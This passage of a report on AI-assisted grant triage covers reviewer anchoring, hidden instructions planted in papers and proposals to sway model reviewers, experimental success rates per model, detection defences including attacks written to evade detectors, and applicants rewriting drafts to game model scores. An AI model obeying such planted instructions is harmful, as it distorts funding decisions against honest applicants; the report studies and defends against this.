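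Varapaev and colleagues' data on nonprofit applications show a similar pull toward the model's scores. The model's scores averaged 0.57 points above those of the original reviewers, but only 0.24 points above those of later reviewers who had read its draft first, as anchoring would predict. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for whole applications and the second is for single criteria. The later reviewers may also simply have been more generous.

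In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But the same participants made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer could similarly distrust the model in general and still skim the proposals it firmly rejects.

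Checking the model's rejections is also dull work that rarely changes anything, because by the earlier estimate only about one in 40 of the proposals in a model's lowest fifth belongs to the best tenth. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that people become harder and more expensive to motivate as the AI they oversee becomes more reliable. Reviewers could therefore check a better triage model less carefully, although the argument is theoretical and no one has tested it on grant review.

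Who signs the decision matters less than what that person knew before seeing the model's opinion. If reviewers read the proposal and record a score before they see any model text, the text can't influence that score, and the funder can measure how much reviewers change their scores after reading it. But this removes most of the time savings, because reviewers still read every proposal.

A cheaper option is to have people check only the proposals that the model recommends rejecting, as la Caixa does with two experts. But if checkers know this, they know the model's recommendation before they read a proposal. A funder could mix in some proposals that the model scored highly, without telling the checkers which ones. If the checkers rejected those nearly as often as the low-scoring ones, the funder would know that the checkers were influenced by the expectation that the model had scored every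 proposal poorly.

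## Hidden instructions in submitted documents

A hidden instruction can affect a model that scores proposals as well as one that summarises them, because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. For scoring, that text includes the funder's criteria, the request for a score and the proposal, and training has taught the model to act on requests wherever they occur. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) attribute this weakness to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which cannot reliably separate instructions from material to work on. Developers train models to give some text priority over other text, but this only makes them less likely to obey a planted instruction.

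### How the practice came to light

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the site for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Most demanded only a favourable review or a recommendation to accept. Three outlined the whole review, with strengths to praise and harmless weaknesses to mention. Many used nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another.

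Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites but regards 18 as a minimum, because authors can plant an instruction in the version they submit to a conference and remove it before they post the paper. The trick was already in use elsewhere. In 2023 a researcher had used hidden text on a web page to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information, and job applicants had put similar text in their CVs.

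One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the instruction as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects that defence because a trap needs only to expose the reviewer, whereas these instructions all favoured the author. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) did find a real trap in a preprint, which asked any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase so that the authors could recognise its reviews. Applicants to a funder that openly uses a model could not defend a hidden instruction as a trap, since no reviewer would be breaking a rule.

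### Effects on reviews of papers

Nearly all the experiments used papers submitted to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, which publishes its reviews and its rejected papers. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers from 2024 in three versions: unchanged, with a short hidden request for high scores, and with one for low scores. The table shows how often each model gave a rating that counted as borderline acceptance or better. Human reviewers did so 43% of the time. The last column shows how often a model gave a rating that ICLR's form does not allow, usually a 4.

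| Model | Unchanged | Request for high scores | Request for low scores | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
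| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

When asked for high scores, four models reached 100% acceptance, but three of them had already accepted 85 to 99% of the unchanged papers, so their rates could not rise much. The request for low scores is better evidence that hidden instructions can control the ratings, because it took five models from accepting most papers to accepting none. The three models that hardly reacted to either request also gave invalid ratings for more than half the papers, so their apparent resistance may reflect a general failure to follow instructions. One of them, Qwen 3 32B, was also in the UK test on proposals, and its result here is not good evidence that a funder could use it safely.

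Collu and colleagues started with a crude instruction of the kind found in the 2025 preprints. They planted it in two papers that ICLR had rejected, and had GPT-4o review each paper five times with the instruction and five times without. One paper's average rating was 8.3 out of 10 without the instruction and 8.7 with it, and the other's was 8.0 in both cases. The reviews still listed weaknesses. The test was too small, and the ratings without the instruction too close to the top, to show much about hidden instructions in general. Collu and colleagues then wrote stronger instructions and planted them in 26 rejected papers. These generally succeeded against ChatGPT. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, though success depended heavily on tailoring the attack to the model. Attacks designed without knowledge of the model could still work.

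Three studies tested hidden instructions on GPT-5-mini and got different results. In Keuper's test, the hidden request raised the model's acceptance rate from 54% to 100%. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. A general instruction to be positive raised the model's average rating only from 6.86 to 7.21 and barely changed the strengths and weaknesses it listed. Instructions aimed at a single item on the review form had more effect. One produced a perfect score in 30% of cases, though the model never gave one otherwise. Another reduced the list of weaknesses to a single item, also in 30% of cases. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a hidden instruction raised the score to 8 or more for only 7 to 8% of the papers that GPT-5-mini had first scored below 8.

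Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. A paper rated 5 needs to rise only one step to count as accepted in Keuper's test, but must reach 8 to count in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. The wording of the hidden instruction also matters. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, copied four instructions from the 2025 preprints into 100 ICLR papers and had five models review the papers. GPT-5's average rating rose by 0.05 points with one instruction and by 1.24 with another. The instruction that moved DeepSeek's model most, by 2.80 points, moved GPT-5 by only 0.20.

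The reviewing prompt sets the baseline score that a hidden instruction has to raise. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the same unaltered ICLR papers under three prompts. The share of papers that scored 8 was 66% when the prompt gave no guidance on the scale, 50% when it included a reference paper for each score, and 7% when it demanded a very harsh reviewer. Lin reports, from an informal check, that hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. However, a strict prompt is not a dependable defence. Keuper's prompt told the models that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of papers, and most of the models still followed the hidden requests.

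Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, the open-weight model that Thorne and colleagues used to review real EPSRC proposals. One fixed instruction raised its average rating from 6.07 to 9.61. These ratings were averaged over three reviews per paper, so repeating the review did not prevent the manipulation. In a smaller check, DeepSeek's model gave the attacked papers average ratings between 9.88 and 10 at every randomness setting the researchers tried.

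*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, the largest 2026 test, covered 12 models and 898 papers. Its main comparison used a single blunt hidden order. Among papers that a model had first scored below 8, the order raised about 71% to 8 or more with Gemini 3 Flash, 1.8% with GPT-5.4 and none with GPT-5.4-mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised at most 8% at any conference. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. But GPT-5's uneven results in Zhou and colleagues' test show that a model can resist one wording and follow another, so the GPT-5.4 figure is best read as resistance to this particular order.

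In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested four reviewing systems, each of which runs one or more models through several steps, on 50 rejected papers. The hidden text strongly influenced all four systems. In the researchers' own system, the average rating rose by only 0.26 points, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.85. Some ratings rose a lot, while others fell sharply because the system detected the manipulation in 8 of the 50 papers and usually treated it as a serious ethical violation. No published test appears to cover the leading models of late 2026.

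### Models that accept almost everything

Models often rate papers too generously even without an attack. Keuper's abstract reports acceptance rates above 95% for many models, but the paper's results show this for only two of the ten. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's ratings would have let through 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers (95.8%). They set the passing score at 5.0 because at least 95% of the papers accepted at the lowest tier had human scores above that. Many rejected papers would also pass on their human scores, so the 95.8% overstates how much worse the model is.

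Not all models score papers higher than humans do. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Llama 3.3 70B rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human reviewers, while GPT-5.4 rated the two sets of ICLR papers about half a point below them.

Zhu and colleagues found that the model's extra points went mainly to weak papers, which can change the ranking in a way that a uniform increase would not. Papers that human reviewers rated 3.5 on average scored 2.48 points higher with the model, while papers they rated 7.5 on average scored 0.34 points lower. Some of this is inevitable, because the papers with the lowest human averages include some that were unlucky with their reviewers, and almost any second judge would rate those higher. The rest is a problem for triage, which depends on identifying the weakest submissions.

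### What carries over to proposals

No published experiment appears to have tested hidden instructions in research proposals. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists them among the threats to a funder that uses a model and proposes a design, but does not test it.

The weakness is in the model, whatever the kind of document, so a funder should expect attacks on proposals to work too. None of these studies included Gemma 3 27B, the best model in the UK test, so it is unknown how well the attacks would work on it. Gemma's scores are bunched together, so even a weak attack would help an applicant. The 0.35-point gain in Zhu and colleagues' test equals about 0.19 points on UKRI's six-point scale, which would lift a proposal from the 20th to about the 42nd percentile of Gemma's ranking.

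The damage depends on how the funder uses the score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants plant an instruction that always works, and the funder cuts the 200 lowest-ranked proposals. About 10 of the 50 would otherwise have been cut, so about 10 honest proposals from just above the cutoff are cut instead. On the earlier assumptions, fewer than one of those 10 would be among the best 100. The applicants who cheated still have to convince three human reviewers to win a grant.

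If half the applicants cheat, all 200 cuts come from the 500 honest ones, who lose about 16% of their best proposals instead of 5%. A model that serves as third reviewer is easier to exploit. An instruction that raised its score from 4.7 to 6 would add 0.43 to the average of three reviews, enough to lift a proposal's average from 4.1 to above the ESRC's old threshold of 4.5.

Outsiders would also find it harder to expose hidden instructions in proposals. Lin could search for the 2025 instructions because the papers were public. Proposals are confidential, and human reviewers see only the rendered page, so the funder has to inspect the files itself.

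### Defences and what they cost

Asking applicants to paste plain text into a web form is the simplest protection, because readers can then see anything addressed to the model. Figures and equations are harder to submit this way. Converting an uploaded file to plain text can make things worse, because it keeps the hidden words but removes the formatting that hid them. Keuper checked several common tools and found that those that extracted text directly from the file passed the hidden instruction on to the model.

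Bicakci's design strips each file down to the text a person could read, records anything suspicious and keeps digital fingerprints of the original and cleaned versions. An isolated processor would then sign a record of which model, criteria and text produced the score. An auditor could check the record without the funder publishing its model or criteria, which applicants could exploit. The record would prove that the funder followed its stated procedure, but not that the score was fair.

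A funder can also have software read an image of each page, as a person would. In Keuper's test, the tool that worked from images ignored the hidden text. Zhou and colleagues note that their attack would not affect a system that read only page images. Page images can still include visible text that people overlook. Software also makes errors when reading images, and the UK test suggested that these may lower scores.

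Murray's tool, PhantomLint, searches a file's text for passages that resemble instructions to a model, then checks whether the same words appear in an image of that part of the page. It found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, most of them CVs and preprints. Among 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, another machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false. It took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, so 1,000 proposals of similar length would take about 19 hours.

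The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well the tool works. Murray collected most of the documents by searching for phrases known from earlier cases, and the tool looks for passages that resemble phrases on a similar list, so it could miss an instruction worded differently. The tool also found no hidden instructions in the accepted ICML papers, although the organisers had reported some. Either the authors had removed them from the final versions or the tool missed them.

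Wider checks cause more false alarms. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), a study of files whose text differs from what the page displays, found that harmless files rarely triggered warnings about hidden text, but academic files often triggered warnings about fonts. In its manual check of 30 of these font warnings, all were harmless and most came from ordinary typesetting software. Narrower checks can miss attacks. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that a detector that reads only the file's text can miss an attack that appears in the page image, and one that reads only the image can miss what is in the file.

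Suppose 5 of 1,000 proposals contain hidden instructions. At Murray's false alarm rate, the system would also flag about one innocent applicant, but at a rate of 5% it would flag about 50. Staff could check the flagged files in a few hours, but rejecting them all automatically would be seriously unjust to the innocent applicants.

Keeping instructions apart from data inside the model has worked less well. Keuper put the reviewing instructions in the system prompt and the paper in a separate message, and most models still followed the planted text. Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek's model, which gave the clean papers an average rating of 7.06 and the attacked ones 10.00, and tried asking it to look for planted instructions. The table shows the results for the 100 attacked papers, with errors measured against each paper's clean score.

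| Defence | Attacks detected | Average rating | More than 1.5 points too high | More than 1.5 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and score in one step | 99% | 7.27 | 25 papers | 17 papers |
| Separate detector | 88% | 7.38 | 12 papers | 0 papers |
| Separate detector with a reviewer's role | 97% | 7.14 | 3 papers | 0 papers |
| One step, attack written to avoid detection | 24% | 8.11 | 30 papers | 1 paper |

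With the one-step defence, 42 of the 100 papers still had a badly wrong score, either too high or too low, even though the detection rate and the average look excellent. A separate detector does better because it removes the planted text before the scoring model reads the paper. The one-step defence's detection rate fell to 24% when the researchers had a model write instructions designed to escape it, and they did not report the same test for the separate detector. These figures come only from attacked papers, so they do not show how often a detector would flag an honest author's paper.

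The cheapest sound approach for a funder is probably to control what reaches the model, by using plain-text forms or page images, and to use detectors only to choose files for staff to inspect. This doesn't address visible text that an applicant has polished to get a better rating from the model.

### Rules and penalties

ICLR's rules for 2026 class hidden instructions to a model as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. It is much less clear how many authors conferences have punished, and how. The ICML 2025 organisers announced that they had found hidden instructions in papers they had already accepted. Murray found a hidden instruction in a preprint that seemed to be under review at ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences, and told its editors. Lin records one consequence among the authors caught in July 2025, a planned withdrawal.

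Lin classes hidden instructions as a questionable research practice, a category below misconduct, partly because some authors may have copied the text without thinking it through. NIH's definition of misconduct covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so a funder that relied on it might be unable to treat a hidden instruction as misconduct. It would be safer to ban hidden instructions explicitly in the terms of each call.

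Funders can enforce their rules more strongly than conferences can, since they deal with the applicant's university as well as the applicant and can refuse future applications from both. But a grant is also worth more than a paper, so applicants are more tempted to hide instructions. Because an accusation needs evidence that the applicant can contest, Bicakci would have the funder log suspicious text instead of silently deleting it.

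## Applicants who write for the model

An applicant can rewrite a proposal until a model scores it highly. Unlike a hidden instruction, this leaves no evidence in the file, and it breaks no rule in most competitions. No published study appears to document applicants doing this to a funder's own model. The available evidence consists of figures on how much applicants already use models, and experiments in which papers or simulated proposals are revised using a model's reviews.

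### Model use in US proposals

The best data on real applicants come from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Northwestern University. The team obtained every proposal that two large US universities had submitted for grants starting between 2021 and 2025. About 4,100 went to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of science. Unlike public records, these files include unfunded proposals. The team also collected the abstracts of the 131,000 awards that the two agencies made over the same period. The study appeared as a preprint in January 2026 and in the journal *PNAS* in August.

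They estimated model use from the words in each abstract. For each agency, they took several thousand abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and then expand it again to its original length. Some words are much more common in the rewritten versions. If P is the probability of a sentence in human writing and Q its probability in rewritten text, the probability of a sentence in a new abstract is

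(1 − α) × P + α × Q

where α is the share of sentences that a model wrote or altered. The method picks the α that makes the words in the abstract most likely.

The estimate was flat until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023 in both submissions and awards, though levels were lower at NIH. Applicants split into two groups, one whose abstracts had an α near zero and one whose abstracts had an α of around 10 to 15%.

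Abstracts with a higher α were less distinctive. The researchers measured distinctiveness by turning each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. Moving from low to high model use (from the 25th to the 75th percentile of α) was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and about 4 among NIH awards. The comparison is between proposals by the same investigator, so the drop isn't just a result of conventional researchers using models more.

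At NIH, the same change in α was associated with a funding rate about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more publications, though not significantly more highly cited ones. At NSF, α was not significantly associated with funding or publications.

None of this shows that anyone gamed a reviewer. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says that both agencies rely on human review, as far as the team knows, and that the team "can only speculate" about the cause. One possibility is that NIH reviewers reward safe, feasible projects and that drafting with a model helps proposals look safe and feasible.

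Comparing each investigator's applications only with one another also doesn't rule out other explanations. People may use a model most on the applications they care about most, or on resubmissions that already incorporate reviewers' comments. The difference between the agencies may also be smaller than it looks, because 1,600 NSF submissions from two universities could easily be too few to detect a 4-point effect.

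The measure also covers only abstracts, and it misses applicants who used a model to develop ideas but wrote the text themselves. Its examples of model text came from GPT-3.5, so it may miss some writing by newer models. It may also count people who have simply picked up the models' vocabulary.

### How much of the growth in applications is due to AI

The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* says that 12 funders that work with the institute reported 17% more applications in 2024 than in 2022, and 57% more in 2025. The increase to 2025 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who published the figures in *Nature*, think AI played a significant part. But they say it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" its role, according to Times Higher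 Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

The spread between schemes is a reason for caution. Applicants to the British Academy had access to the same models as applicants to the EU. If models had raised applications by the same proportion everywhere, that proportion could be no more than 14%, unless something else was pushing British Academy applications down. Models may matter more in some schemes than in others, for instance where writing time was the main obstacle to applying. But then the average of 57% is a poor guide to the effect of AI in any one competition.

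The Marie Curie figures show that many causes can overlap. Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* gives 8,039 applicants for 2023. The European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025) gives 10,360 for 2024 and 17,066 for 2025. The 142% rise from 2022 to 2025 implies roughly 7,050 for 2022, so annual growth was about 14%, then 29%, then 65%, with ChatGPT available throughout.

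Agence Europe's *EU research grants attract a record 17,058 applications from scientists worldwide* (2025) credits the latest increase to "Choose Europe for Science", a campaign to attract researchers to Europe. Researchers based in the US submitted 998 applications in 2025. Even if none had applied in 2024, they would account for only 15% of the 6,706 additional applications, although the campaign may have drawn people from elsewhere too. Low success rates can also increase competition in later rounds, because they leave more rejected applicants who may try again.

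AI probably explains a substantial share of the growth, but nobody yet knows whether it is a fifth or most of it. That share may increase, since AI agents can now gather the material for an application, write it and submit it. Rees argues in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) that the cost of producing one more application is falling to zero, and Wilsdon adds that growth looks even faster in early data for 2026.

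Whatever its cause, growth in applications makes triage harsher. A funder that can review 1,000 proposals and receives 1,570 has to cut 36% of them. On the assumptions used earlier for the UK data, a model making that cut alone would reject about 14% of the best tenth of proposals, compared with 5% if it cut one fifth of all proposals.

### The model as a stand-in reviewer

An applicant who expects a model to read the proposal can test drafts on a model first. They give it the funder's published criteria, ask it to score a draft and list weaknesses, revise the draft, and ask for a new score. After several rounds, they submit the version with the highest score.

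Rehearsing for a model is much easier than rehearsing for human reviewers, whose identity the applicant doesn't know. Thelwall and colleagues published their prompts, and their best model is open-weight, so if UKRI used that set-up, any applicant could run a close copy of it.

Some drafting software already scores and revises proposals in a loop. In *FundingClaw*, the proposal-writing system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one agent marks the draft out of ten for logic, compliance, scientific merit and feasibility, and lists corrections. The system makes the corrections and repeats the process until the draft scores at least 8 or has been through three rounds, or eight in the most thorough setting. Liu and colleagues found that removing this step lowered the finished proposals' scores, which a model also gave, but that removing the system's literature search or its analysis of why the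 research matters lowered them more.

Part of what the applicant gains by keeping the top-scoring draft is an illusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant writes ten drafts of one project. The model's long-run average scores for them have a standard deviation of 0.2 points on UKRI's six-point scale, and a single score adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.28. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft will appear to be better than a typical one by

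1.54 × √(0.2² + 0.28²) = 0.53 points.

Only about a third of the apparent gain, 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.28²), is real, so the expected gain is 0.18 points when the funder's model scores the draft afresh. An applicant who averages ten scores per draft, as the UK researchers did, cuts the error from 0.28 to 0.09. The apparent gain is then 0.34 and the lasting gain 0.28. If the funder uses a different model, whose long-run average scores for the drafts correlate at 0.5 with those of the stand-in, about half of the lasting gain remains.

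### Gains from revision in experiments

Only one experiment appears to have run such a loop on research proposals. Wang and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 write proposals for telescope time, review them and revise them. The share that the reviewer accepted rose from about 33% to 99%. This is weak evidence because the same model did the writing and the reviewing, and human experts did not check whether the revised proposals were better. It does show that a model can use its own comments to revise proposals so that it accepts them, which is what an applicant with a copy of the funder's model would want.

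The most careful tests used papers rather than proposals. *Review Arcade* put 984 papers submitted to language-processing conferences through ten rounds of review and editing, with Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor. It also rescored unedited papers to measure how much scores vary by chance.

| Editing allowed | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
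| Cosmetic changes only, with other changes forbidden | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Cosmetic changes, without an explicit ban on others | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any change, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

More than a quarter of unedited papers scored higher when reviewed a second time (first row), and cosmetic editing raised that share by only 9 percentage points, to 36%. The average gain from editing was small, at a fifth of a standard deviation, though it was about a third for papers that the conferences had rejected. Allowing the model to fabricate evidence helped no more than cosmetic editing did. The model rarely fabricated any, and changes to the methods may have introduced inconsistencies that the reviewing model penalised.

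Other experiments found larger gains. Baumann and colleagues raised scores by 0.45 points out of ten with a single automatic rewrite that cost about $0.25 per paper. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of rewriting raise scores. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR papers, changing one feature of the presentation at a time. The rewrites were meant to preserve the science, and five models reviewed them.

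Emphasising favourable comparisons in the evidence more strongly raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and claiming novelty more assertively raised it by 0.19. Playing these features down lowered the score by 0.30 and 0.35 points respectively. More sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. A strict reviewing prompt lowered all scores by an average of 1.36 points but did not consistently make the models less sensitive to presentation.

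The loop of review and rewriting added little in this experiment. Rewriting with a reviewer's comments did not consistently raise scores more than a second rewrite without them, and gains shrank after the second pass. Changing all six features at once produced substantial gains when Claude did the rewriting and almost none when GPT-5.5 did. Low-scoring papers tended to gain, while high-scoring papers tended to lose. Some of that is chance, since unusually low or high scores tend to be followed by more average ones. But if rewriting also caused part of the pattern, the proposals nearest to rejection have the most to gain.

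By contrast, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *AppliedScientist* that their system improved rejected papers more when it was given reviewers' comments than when it was given a fixed instruction to improve them. The results probably differ because this system could also improve the experiments, so it could fix substantial problems that the comments raised. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea.

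*HLER* (2026), which describes a system that writes economics papers, shows the same pattern. The average score from a model reviewer rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of ten over successive revisions. The clarity score rose by 2.1 points and the novelty score by only 0.3.

A proposal is easier to improve in this way than a paper. Answering a criticism of a paper's experiments means running new ones, but an applicant can answer a criticism of a proposal's plan by adding a risk table, a fallback method or a more detailed timeline. A model can write any of these in seconds, whether or not the team could carry out the plan. The gains on feasibility could therefore be larger for proposals and be weaker evidence of a better project, though no one has tested this.

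Revision may not overcome a model's tendency to score some topics low. In *LLM-REVal*, some human-written papers remained below the acceptance threshold after as many as six rounds of revision. They included analyses of how models fail, audits of bias and studies of attacks on models' safeguards. An applicant with such a project could raise its score more by changing the topic than by improving the text.

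### What 0.3 points buys

In the first EPSRC call in the UK data, Gemma 3 27B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the human reviewers' scores. Suppose an applicant's revisions add 0.3 points to a proposal that would otherwise be exactly in the middle. Those points would lift it to about the 85th percentile of the model's scores (1.03 standard deviations), but only to about the 64th percentile of the human reviewers' scores (0.37 standard deviations).

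A gain of 0.3 is plausible. Baumann and colleagues measured a gain of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, which corresponds to 0.25 on UKRI's six-point scale, but they used different models and tested them on papers rather than proposals.

The effect at the bottom matters more for triage. If the funder rejects the lowest fifth, a gain of 0.3 points lifts a proposal above the cutoff unless it started in the lowest 3% of the model's ranking. About 85% of the proposals due for rejection could therefore avoid it with that gain, compared with about 43% under human scores.

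Rescaling the model's scores to match the reviewers' spread would not help, because it would also increase the applicant's gain from 0.3 points to 0.85. If a funder used the rescaled model as one of three equally weighted reviewers, the applicant's average score would rise by 0.28 points.

### Quotas and thresholds

Who is harmed by gaming depends on the rejection rule. Under a fixed quota, such as the lowest-ranked 200 of 1,000 proposals, each applicant who escapes rejection by gaming pushes someone else into it, as with hidden instructions. A fixed threshold rejects every proposal below a set score, however many there are. The table assumes that both rules would reject 20% of proposals if nobody gamed the model, that gaming adds 0.3 points to a score, and that applicants who game have proposals as good as everyone else's. The spread of scores comes from the EPSRC example. The column on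 the best honest proposals covers the 10% of honest proposals with the highest shared judgement, and uses the model's estimated agreement with reviewers.

| Applicants who game | Quota: honest proposals rejected | Quota: gamed proposals rejected | Quota: best honest proposals lost | Threshold: honest proposals rejected | Threshold: total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | 5% | 20% | 200 |
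| 20% | 24% | 4% | 7% | 20% | 166 |
| 50% | 33% | 7% | 12% | 20% | 115 |
| 90% | 52% | 16% | 26% | 20% | 47 |
| All | – | 20% | – | – | 30 |

Under the quota, the funder saves the same amount of work however many applicants game the model, but honest applicants are rejected more often. When half the applicants game it, honest proposals are almost five times as likely to be rejected as gamed ones. Under the threshold, gaming doesn't change honest applicants' risk at triage. It mainly affects the funder, which has to send more proposals to reviewers. Honest applicants still lose some grants, because a few of the weak proposals that get through will win funding on lucky reviews.

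A threshold also makes the problem visible, because the number of rejections falls. Human reviewers' scores gave a similar signal in the Marie Curie fellowships, where Bulla and Mikula reported that a shrinking share of proposals fell below the threshold. Under a quota, the funder would reject the usual 200 proposals every year and might never notice that it was rejecting different people.

The protection lasts only while the funder keeps the threshold fixed. If the funder raises it each year to bring the workload back down, the threshold becomes a quota with a year's delay. The funder also has to keep the same model and prompt, or recalibrate the threshold on old proposals whenever it changes them. Rejecting proposals below a fixed score, but never more than a set share of all proposals, would limit both problems.

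The last row of the table shows that a quota harms the ranking least when everyone games equally well, because the damage comes from differences in how well applicants game. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, prove a general version of this for an employer with a fixed number of jobs. The employer can see each applicant's record but has to infer other qualities from materials that some applicants can inflate more easily than others. As the differences in that ability grow, the best rule, counting the applicants' effort as well as the employer's benefit, approaches hiring on the record alone.

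Qian and Yu's model assumes that among applicants with equal records, skill at inflating materials is unrelated to real quality, which seems a reasonable first guess for grants. The best rule in their model also keeps a small second route that admits some applicants with weaker records on the strength of demanding written materials.

Rees and Wilsdon make a similar recommendation without the mathematics. They urge funders to put less weight on written proposals and more on the investigators, their teams and their earlier research. The Research on Research Institute warns that such systems could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded and disadvantage early-career researchers and emerging fields.

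### The case for the applicants

Many applicants who use a model are not trying to trick anyone. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) criticises the effect of AI on funding but accepts that it can reduce the disadvantage of weaker writers and people working in a second language. Liu and colleagues designed *FundingClaw* partly for researchers without the professional grant-writing support that wealthy universities have provided for years. Qian and Yu cite an experiment by Wiles and others in which software that corrected job applicants' writing, but did not write for them, increased hiring by making their résumés clearer. If a proposal scores higher because the reader can understand it better, the higher score is more accurate.

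Applicants have also always written for their reviewers. They study the criteria, borrow successful applications and ask colleagues who have sat on panels to read drafts. Qian, Wen and colleagues cite earlier research that linked promotional language in proposals to winning funding. When they removed 139 promotional words from their own analysis, their estimates of model use barely changed, so the models' influence on these abstracts isn't limited to promotional language.

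These are good arguments against treating model use as cheating, but they are weaker as a defence of the model's scores. A colleague who reads a draft is guessing what unknown reviewers will think, while an applicant with the funder's model can test drafts on it a hundred times before submitting. It therefore matters whether human reviewers also prefer the revised version. If they do, as may have happened at NIH, the help may have improved the proposal or at least its presentation. If only the model prefers it, as with the machine-written physics proposals that Liu and colleagues tested in Tokyo, the funder learns nothing about the research from the extra score.

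Widespread rewriting can also make texts more alike, an effect that no single applicant notices. Baumann and colleagues' automatic rewrites made the papers' abstracts and introductions 6.5% more similar to one another. If proposals converge in the same way, reviewers will find it harder to tell them apart, and the unusual ones may lose the features that made them stand out.

Bans would not solve this and could make triage less fair. NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' own work, while NSF only encourages applicants to disclose AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). Rees considers bans unenforceable because detectors accuse too many innocent people. If a funder banned drafting with a model and then used a model to reject a fixed share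 of proposals, applicants who ignored the ban would gain the 0.3 points and push some of those who obeyed it into the rejected share.

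## Funding rounds in which a model helped to reject proposals

At least two funders have let a model help reject proposals in live competitions. The la Caixa Foundation in Spain has done so since 2023, after a trial on a full round, and people check every rejection. CRANE, a UK network of cybersecurity researchers, did it in 2026 without such a check, and its AI tool rejected half the applications before anyone had read them. After protests, the network agreed to review all of them again.

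### How la Caixa trained its models

La Caixa, one of the largest charities in southern Europe, funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal through its CaixaResearch Health programme. The programme offers up to €500,000 over three years for a single organisation and up to €1 million for a consortium. It receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about one in 20. About 200 outside experts score the applications from 1 to 8, and about 80 applicants go on to interviews, which decide the awards. Reviewers had complained that the foundation often sent them immature proposals, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a *Nature* news report.

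In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system that the foundation built in response. They work for the foundation or for the two companies that helped it, so their evaluation isn't independent, but they are open about the system's mistakes.

The system consists of three language models from the BERT family. They sort text into categories and do not write any, although Science|Business calls the system generative AI. All three were already trained on biomedical literature, and the foundation trained them further on the full text of its past applications and the reviewers' scores. It left out applicants' names and organisations and, according to Newman-Griffis and colleagues, the section on the team's research background. The models therefore assess only the project, while the reviewers also score the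 team.

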